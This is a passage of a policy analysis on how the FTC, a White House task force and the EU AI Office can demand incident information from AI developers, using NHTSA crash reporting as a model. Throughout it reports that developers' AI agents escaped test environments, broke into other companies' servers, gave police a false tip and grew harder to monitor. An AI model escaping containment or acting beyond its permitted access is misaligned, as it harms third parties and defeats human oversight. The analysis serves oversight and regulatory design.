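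The FTC sent its civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that demands to third parties will follow. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. An FTC spokesman said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November the agency had announced no legal action against either developer and no date for the testimony.

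The request for marketing materials suggests that a lawsuit might allege deception. If a company advertised its agents as well controlled while its incident logs showed otherwise, the FTC could bring such a case without deciding how well controlled an agent should be. An unfairness case would require the agency to take a position on safety itself. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* points to a precedent in the FTC's past action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. Similar cases against AI developers could gradually establish what counts as reasonable containment of an agent.

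The FTC chose the instrument designed for enforcing existing law, though it could have sent 6(b) orders about safety incidents instead. Officials' remarks also suggest a focus on enforcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the White House's work on AI, said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should answer for harm their chatbots cause. He said the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own.

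Ferguson's reading of the logs makes it easier to hold companies responsible under existing law, but it could complicate incident reporting. Under the October guidance, a control incident must involve "uninstructed" action. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes anything the operator, or an attacker, directed the agent to do. A developer that adopted Ferguson's description of a hack could argue that no control incident occurred. If the FTC asks about control incidents, it should also ask for every case in which an agent entered an outside system, regardless of the agent's instructions.

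An investigation can influence a company even if it never leads to a lawsuit. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned investors that the FTC's inquiry might lead to substantial costs and design changes to its models. But such changes depend on a company's guess about what the FTC will object to. Other developers may guess differently or wait to see whether anyone gets sued.

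### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October 2026. His administration calls AI "super intelligence". Clayton chairs the group, and its three vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement stated no authority for the group.

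On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the instruction. The Force called reporting a national security obligation and said it was not optional. But it named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a later warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

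These statements probably do not create a legal duty. A president can instruct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose obligations on private companies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority to prevent a strike. The Force's plans also suggest that no such duty exists yet. Its charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October, eight days after the first statement, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering compulsory reporting.

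The Force's leaders have other ways to put pressure on developers. The Pentagon can write incident reporting into its contracts, as it already does for cyber incidents, which defence contractors must report within 72 hours. This requirement would apply only to developers that sell to the government, and only to the systems their contracts cover. The Commerce Department could ask about incidents in a section 705 survey. Ferguson can pursue a company through the FTC.

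But Ferguson's two roles may also discourage reporting. Clayton has called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between developers and government. A developer that reports an incident to the Force is telling a group whose vice chair runs the agency investigating the industry. Its lawyers will want to check every sentence and may advise it to say as little as possible. A compulsory scheme can reduce this problem by limiting how reports can be used as evidence against the companies that file them.

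The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until about 12 February 2027, to give Trump a report on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The president's science advisers will prepare a separate report on risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and what the plan calls "model control and accountability". Michael's committee will design the system developers use to notify the government of incidents. Stan notes that, according to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

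The Force can recommend a rule or a statute but cannot make either. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised it for lacking congressional authorisation. A lasting reporting duty would need that authorisation. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Unless he changes his mind or Congress passes one of the pending bills, the Force will probably produce only a report and a voluntary notification system.

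Its most concrete results so far come from the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed on 29 September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they are not supposed to enter. By 31 January 2027 they would adopt minimum internal standards and "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

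These commitments concern conduct, and both dates fall before the Force's report is due, so the Force could check whether the companies met them before deciding what to recommend. Missing a date would break no law in itself. But a company that falsely claimed in public to have an external auditor would risk an FTC case for deceiving its customers, even though signing the accord was voluntary. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises this way. The weakness of this approach is that it rewards vague promises, since a company can hardly break a promise to aim for something.

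### What courts allow

Courts give agencies a lot of room to demand information. The leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), concerned section 6(b). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later demanded reports showing how they had complied. Morton Salt refused. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC and set a test: the inquiry must lie within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that companies are obeying the law, even if its motive is "nothing more than official curiosity". The Court would reject only a demand so sweeping and so unrelated to the inquiry that it exceeded the agency's power.

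Companies can also object that a demand is too burdensome, but they rarely win. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble showing that answering 50 pages of questions would do that.

Developers have a better argument on the first part of the *Morton Salt* test, the agency's authority. The 2023 reporting duty relied on a power to study whether industry can support national defence. A developer could have argued that red-team results on a commercial chatbot have little to do with that. The government could have replied that the armed forces use the same models and need to know whether they are reliable. Trump revoked the order before any court had to decide, so the same uncertainty would apply to a new survey under section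 705.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits the government's power to force developers to speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have let the government require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled at a preliminary stage against parts of two California laws for this reason. One required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

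An agency can avoid most of this trouble by asking for facts, such as how many times an agent left its test environment last year. A question like "How likely is your model to radicalise its users?" requires the company to judge which ideas are radical, and a court might see that as forcing it to express an opinion. Keeping the answers confidential also helps, because the company doesn't have to address the public, but it may not be enough. Under the California children's law, companies had to give their assessments only to the state, and only on request, and the court still objected.

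The First Amendment also protects people from investigations that punish them for what they have said. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to Media Matters, a media watchdog, because the agency was probably retaliating for its reporting. METR publishes findings about AI companies and their models, and could raise the same objection if it had evidence that the FTC was reacting to them. Receiving a demand would not be enough evidence, because METR holds records of the incidents under investigation, which is an ordinary reason to question it.

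### Paperwork clearance

The Paperwork Reduction Act often constrains a study more than the Constitution does. Under the act, a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to ask ten or more parties the same questions within a year. The agency must first publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It then submits the questions to OMB, which takes comments for another 30 days and has up to 60 days to decide. If an agency doesn't get the required approval, companies can ignore the questions without penalty.

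The two notice periods and the decision take three or four months even if nothing goes wrong, and clearance can take much longer. The FTC published its plan to study companies that buy patents to sue over them in September 2013 and got approval in August 2014. In the earlier example, a regulator 90% sure of a danger could wait about four months at most, and clearance alone could use up that time.

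The threshold helps explain why the FTC's recent orders on AI partnerships, chatbots and pricing each went to between five and nine companies. With nine recipients, the agency can act as soon as the commissioners vote, but it gets no information directly from other companies. This may not matter much for a study of only the largest AI developers, but it matters more if the agency also wants to question the cloud providers that host their models, the firms that test them and the smaller developers that build on them.

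Even a request to fewer than ten developers may need clearance. Under the budget office's regulations, questions addressed to all or most of an industry count as going to ten or more parties unless the agency can show otherwise. If the industry is defined as companies that train the most advanced models, a request to six of them might cover most of it. The agency could reply that the industry includes every company that develops AI, and that six is a small sample. The agency would be wise to settle this with the budget office before sending the orders, because a developer that wants to delay will raise it.

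The FTC can send civil investigative demands to any number of companies without clearance, because these demands are exempt from the Paperwork Reduction Act. The law therefore makes it easier to investigate twenty developers for possible wrongdoing than to ask all twenty how they test their models. An agency that wants to question a whole industry in order to write a rule should apply for clearance as soon as it knows roughly what it will ask, and can refine the questions through voluntary interviews while it waits. It can ask the budget office for emergency approval by a specific date if it has a court or statutory deadline, or evidence that the usual wait would probably lead to public harm.

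## Asking under rules already in force in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can question a whole industry without any equivalent of paperwork clearance. In late August 2026 it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies at once. Unlike the American agencies, it already had rules written for AI models. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office.

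Every provider must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Models above the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations count as carrying "systemic risk" unless the provider shows otherwise. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

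The safety duties in Article 55 are broad. They require an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, for example, without defining "adequate". Independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025, but developers choose whether to sign it. Lawmakers required developers to protect their models but left officials to work out how much protection is enough. Officials can now use the companies' replies to decide this.

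### How a request works

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 91* sets out the formal procedure.

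1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It can skip this step.
2. The Commission sends the request, which gives its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specifies the information required and warns of fines for bad answers.
3. The developer supplies the information. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

The Act sets no standard deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs procedure, lets a developer apply for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes.

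The Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether the developer complies. This power is narrower than the FTC's power to study an industry under section 6(b). It also covers fewer organisations, because the Commission can send an Article 91 request only to a model's provider, not to the cloud company that hosts the model or the firm that tests it.

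The one broader route is through a scientific panel of 60 experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work, which includes warning of systemic risks and developing ways to test models. It can therefore seek information even when nobody doubts that a developer complies.

### Whether a developer can decline a "simple" request

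Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a developer, because under other EU laws a company may ignore a simple request.

On 2 December 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make fake nude images, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reported. The Act lets the Commission ask by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine a company for a false answer to either, but for silence only if it asked by decision. Mondaq describes a similar split under Article 75 of the AI Act, which covers certain AI systems (finished products such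 as chatbots, not the models inside them).

Article 91 contains no such split. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines for failing to comply with a request. A developer therefore has no right to decline a request about its model, whatever the Commission calls the request. The warning required by Article 91 covers bad answers but not a failure to answer. That omission would be a weak defence for a developer that declined, because Article 101 covers both.

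The Commission seems willing to ask twice before fining a company. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and fine the company if the second does too. This resembles the move from a simple request to a decision in other EU laws, although Article 91 does not require two steps. A formal decision would mainly remove any doubt that the request is binding, and would also give the company a clear act to challenge in court.

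Developers can probably refuse questions that would require them to admit breaking the law. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must hand over facts and documents but need not make such an admission. If the same principle applies here, a developer would have to say how many times its agents left their test environment but could refuse to explain why its security was inadequate.

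### From a poor answer to a fine

If the answers don't show whether a developer complies, the European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model without requesting information first if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel.

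Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can demand the source code, the model weights and, for evaluators, the same level of access as the developer's own staff. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. This protects their independence but may leave fewer experts to choose from, since many of the people best able to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

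An evaluation shows only how a model behaves now, so officials still depend on a company's records to learn how often its agents escaped last summer. Mondaq notes that officials can inspect premises and interview people when they investigate AI systems, but Articles 91 to 93 give them no such power over models.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a developer to change its conduct, but the conditions depend on the type of order. The Commission can order a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties without evaluating the model. It can order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If a developer admitted in reply to an information request that its agents keep escaping, the Commission could not order it to contain them based on that admission alone. It would have to evaluate the model, fine the developer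 for breaching its safety duties, or use a separate power to restrict the model's sale or withdraw it.

During a structured dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. This is the most direct way to turn an exchange of information into an enforceable duty, but like an FTC settlement, it binds only the company that agreed to it.

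The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for ignoring a request, far more than for ignoring a 6(b) order. Developers that sign the code of practice may receive a lower fine, since the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting the amount.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a breach, even before it opens proceedings.

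The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or false information. It generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each new information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

### The first requests

The Commission most likely sent its first requests on Monday 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the first requests must have gone out earlier, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August. Euractiv relied on an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said they had gone out that week.

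One set of requests went to some of the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said it covered how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Borak's account differs slightly. A Commission spokesman told her that more than 30 companies had received requests on safety, security and training. Mätzler describes a common request with extra questions for models that carry systemic risk, which may explain the difference.

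The choice of companies affects what officials can learn. According to Virkkunen, the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary or had ignored informal questions. Their answers will show why some companies fail to comply, but not how common the problem is across the industry. The safety questions also didn't go to every developer, because the AI Office had already been in close contact with some of them for months. To compare security practices, officials will have to combine the formal replies with what the others told them in conversation.

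### The follow-up to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission some information before it could compel them to. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that both had told officials about their agents' attacks on other companies before the news became public. Officials said they might follow up "more formally".

On 9 October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. A few days later Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent the requests to the two American companies because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information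 Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen was probably describing the August requests, since they covered the same subjects she listed in October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring), though some outlets treated this as a new investigation.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions about the incidents. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies.

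Fourteen weeks passed between the officials' remark about a formal follow-up and a request for a simple count of incidents. The delay is surprising because the Act already obliges developers to report serious incidents. Virkkunen said both companies had done so, but that the reports didn't give officials a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If a company doesn't know about an incident, the AI Office may learn more from the complaint and whistleblower tools that Mätzler says it has launched than from a second letter.

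The developers could also object that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers take this view because the incidents involved models under test, and the Act exempts testing before release. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Act gives this position some support because it doesn't exempt tests in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's live servers is hard to describe as anything else. No court has ruled on the question.

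Whether the Act applies to a model also affects what the Commission can ask about it. If the Act doesn't apply, information about the model may not be necessary to assess compliance, and the developer could refuse to provide it. The Commission could reply that the information is still necessary because the same security team protects the company's released models. If that argument failed, Article 91 would be weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know the least about.

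Another reason fines for the summer's incidents look uncertain is that both companies' agents broke into outside systems before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to fine. Lawyers would surely contest a penalty for earlier conduct, so the November questions may be more useful for preventing further incidents than for punishing these.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to independently check developers' claims about computing power and test results. As of early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation, required measure or fine in response to the replies.

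### Whether compliance questions can inform new rules

The Commission sends Article 91 requests to find out whether companies obey existing law. A critic could fairly object that these requests are enforcement, and that the answers are not evidence for new rules.

This is partly right. A question about compliance doesn't cover other remedies or their cost. Developers also answer defensively when they could be fined, so they have little reason to volunteer that a better safeguard would be cheap. Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to publish what it learns, so outsiders may never see the evidence. That would make a new requirement harder to justify in public.

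But when a duty is as vague as "adequate" cybersecurity, officials can't check compliance without deciding what the duty means. Suppose six developers describe how they test agents. Four block all traffic to the outside internet, one allows it but has staff watching, and one allows it with nobody watching. The AI Office has to decide whether unwatched access is acceptable before it can say whether the sixth developer complies. Once it has decided, every other developer will want to know the answer, and the AI Office has in effect made a more detailed rule. It has also learned from the replies that most of the industry can already meet that rule.

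The questions influence developers even before the Commission reaches any decision. Mätzler reads the August requests as a guide to what the AI Office expects, and a lawyer advising a developer that received none would be wise to prepare answers to the same questions.

The November question about models becoming harder to monitor concerns where the technology is heading, and officials would want to know the answer even if every developer complied. They can take such answers to the Act's advisory forum, where the AI Office presented a review of recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November, according to Uuk. It is unclear whether that review drew on the companies' replies.

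The objection therefore applies more strongly to using the replies to justify wholly new duties, which would require amending the Act, than to using them to spell out existing duties.

### Routes from replies to detailed requirements

The Commission has several ways to turn what it learns into more detailed requirements without amending the Act.

| Route | What it could settle | Whom it would bind |
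|---|---|---|
| Revised code of practice | What developers promise on testing, security and reporting | Developers that sign |
| Guidelines | How the Commission interprets a duty | No company directly, but they indicate when the Commission will act |
| Harmonised standards | Technical methods that count as compliance | Nobody directly; a developer that follows them is presumed to comply |
| Implementing acts | Procedure, and common rules if the code proves inadequate | All providers concerned |
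| Changed thresholds | Which models count as carrying systemic risk | Providers of the models added |

Guidelines are probably the quickest option, because the European Commission can write them itself. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* already explain when a model counts as general-purpose. In the invented example, new guidelines could state that security is inadequate if test agents have unmonitored internet access. A developer that disagreed could wait for a fine and contest it, and the Court of Justice would not have to accept the Commission's interpretation.

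Revising the code takes longer and in practice needs the developers' consent, since a company that dislikes the new version can decline to sign. But the Act as adopted in 2024 allows the Commission to lay down common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The replies could support such a finding, for instance by showing that officials still learn of incidents from newspapers even when companies follow the code on incident reporting.

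Europe's standards bodies produce harmonised standards, and industry experts do much of the drafting. In September 2026 leading developers were already pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Companies that draft a standard may reveal technical knowledge they would keep from a regulator, but they also choose what to leave out. Officials can check a draft against developers' replies to information requests. If the drafters call a safeguard impractical and two developers have told the AI Office that they use it, officials can ask the drafters to explain the discrepancy.

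Lowering the computing-power threshold would bring more models under the existing duties without making those duties clearer. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Information about dangerous behaviour in models below the threshold would be a reason to lower it.

The Commission used some of these routes before it sent any requests. The code and the guidelines date from 2025, and the Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation in July 2026, so none of them could draw on the replies. The regulation also covers only procedure, not how safe a model must be. In November the AI Office was still analysing the August replies and waiting for more from OpenAI and Anthropic, so this information is unlikely to lead to a more detailed requirement before 2027, and the Act sets no deadline for one.

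## Writing questions that bring complete and true answers

When the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents their agents had caused, the answers depended partly on what each company counted as an incident. An agency can't compare companies' numbers if each company uses its own definition. It also has to decide whom to ask, whether to ask once or continuously, how to measure each company's activity, what format and deadline to set, and who should vouch for the answers.

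The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) faced the same choices in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. It has since amended this Standing General Order three times and explained the changes. The order covers two technologies. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention the whole time.

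### Whom to ask, and for how long

NHTSA can by law order "any person" to file reports or answer questions, not only carmakers. It sent its current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), to chip makers, software firms and shuttle operators as well as carmakers. Only the 106 companies that NHTSA has named must report. It can add others, but a new company has no duty to report until NHTSA notices it and serves it with the order.

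Earlier versions of NHTSA's crash reporting requirement made every company connected with a crash report it, so a carmaker, a software developer and an operator might all describe the same collision. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. One report is now enough unless another company has materially different information.

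An AI regulator should probably keep duplicate reports at first. NHTSA can check a crash report against a police report, but when an agent breaks into another company's servers, the only other accounts may come from the victim and the cloud company that hosted the agent.

The order imposes a standing duty to report that runs for three years from April 2025. Before 2021, NHTSA heard about these crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. It wants continuing reports because manufacturers can change a car's software remotely at any time, which is even more true of AI models. But a standing duty has drawbacks. Because the order has so many recipients, NHTSA needs paperwork clearance, which it had to seek again in 2026 after three years. The order also doesn't cover crashes that a company already knew about when it received the order.

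A regulator starting with AI developers could use a single request to collect the past two years of incidents and test results, and a standing duty to cover new incidents.

### Which events count

NHTSA asks for more reports, and about smaller crashes, when no human is driving.

| What happened | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
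| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Within five days |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this margin, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

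NHTSA wrote its definition of a crash to leave companies little to decide. A car can be "involved" without touching anything, for instance if it brakes suddenly and someone says this made two other vehicles collide. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, so it can't postpone its report by investigating first.

These triggers still exclude anything that stops short of a crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA declined to add near-misses because they would increase the reporting burden. NHTSA can leave them out because it expects about 9,600 reports a year. AI developers have disclosed far fewer serious incidents, so a regulator that ignored their near-misses would miss much of the available evidence.

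### Crashes per mile

NHTSA doesn't ask companies how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the NHTSA web page that carries the data, warns that a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. Suppose two robotaxi companies have the following records.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 | 10 |
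| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |

Company A has four times as many crashes, but its cars crash less than half as often for each mile they drive.

Total mileage can mislead too. Suppose both companies' cars crash once per million miles on motorways and six times per million miles in cities. If company A does 80% of its driving on motorways and company B only 20%, their averages are

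$$A:\ 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2 \qquad B:\ 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5$$

These are the rates in the table, even though the two companies are equally safe on each type of road. To compare them, a regulator would need separate mileage for motorways and cities.

The crash counts may also be incomplete. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. If company B learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is 10 per million miles. NHTSA points out that a company may report more crashes simply because it records data better. Likewise, the AI developer that watches its agents most closely will find the most incidents, so a regulator that publishes raw counts would penalise it for monitoring them well.

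NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system and wasn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage later if it opens an investigation. Crash reports without mileage are enough for finding defects, since a single crash can reveal one, but not for setting a maximum crash rate. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that NHTSA has said a permanent regulation to replace the order might require fleet sizes and mileage. However, NHTSA refused in 2026 to add mileage to the order itself.

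### Format and confidentiality

Every company fills in the same online form, which has fixed fields for facts such as the vehicle, the damage and the road surface, and a space for a narrative. The fixed fields let officials search thousands of reports for a pattern, and the narrative lets a company describe something nobody thought to list. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies got even a simple field wrong by labelling driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct it.

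NHTSA avoided most arguments about trade secrets by deciding in advance that companies could claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative. A company has to tick a box for each claim, put brackets around the confidential words in the narrative and justify the claim in a separate letter. NHTSA publishes almost everything else, apart from personal information.

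Those three items are the ones an outside researcher would most want. A public record that gives the month, the car model and the damage, but not what happened, is of little use for judging the software. An AI regulator could require a short public summary of each incident alongside the confidential account. The summary would name the AI model, describe what the agent did and identify the control that failed, without giving enough detail about the weakness for others to exploit it.

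### Deadlines

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They complained that this forced them to keep staff available at weekends and made mistakes more likely. NHTSA found that its own staff often didn't follow up for several days, and that most companies called about a notable crash anyway. It extended the deadline to five days.

A deadline shorter than the regulator's response time has no benefit, but speed matters more if an agent is still active on someone else's servers. An AI regulator could require a brief alert within a day while the danger continues, and a full report within two weeks. It would need someone on duty to read the alerts.

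The five-day deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, so a company that learns late can still report on time. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Anthropic likewise took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A form should ask for both the date of the incident and the date the company discovered it. If the gap is usually long, the regulator has evidence for a rule on monitoring.

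Until 2025, NHTSA required companies with nothing to report to confirm this every month. It dropped the requirement to save them work. AI regulators should hesitate to copy this change, because without a report they can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody looked, or the company is hiding something. Signing a statement that there were no incidents takes a few minutes, and a company that knows of one would have to lie to sign it.

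### Who signs

The order doesn't require a senior executive to certify that a crash report is accurate. Any authorised employee can submit one through the website. The only certificate it mentions is the one a company must file when it claims confidentiality. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of staff time: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information systems manager. It puts the total cost to all companies at $2.4 million a year, which works out to about $250 per report.

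The company as a whole is liable for late, incomplete or untruthful reports. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. This is far more than the penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order, which is a few hundred dollars a day.

It would be sensible to ask AI developers for two signatures on an answer about an incident. The engineer who investigated it would vouch for the facts, and a senior executive would vouch that the company had searched for other incidents and say where it looked. An executive who must sign has a reason to ask the security team whether anything is missing. Lawyers may then rewrite the answers until they contain very little, which is a reason to leave the engineer's account under the engineer's own name.

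### Cruise's incomplete report

The best-known penalty under the order involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

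In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty and improve its reporting. It also had to tell the agency how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they drove, which NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require of any company. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine. Cruise had already suffered a much larger loss when California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because the state said Cruise had misrepresented the cars' safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

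Every statement in a report like Cruise's can be accurate while the report as a whole misleads. A form with the question "What did the vehicle do between the first impact and its final stop?" would have made the omission harder. Officials could also check the report against the car's camera footage of the crash. An AI developer usually holds the only logs of what its agent did, so a regulator has to make sure the developer keeps them.

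### What the crash reports led to

NHTSA says the reports have informed numerous investigations. In October 2024, for example, it opened one into Tesla's driver-assistance software after finding four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A single report would not have shown that the four cars had a problem in common.

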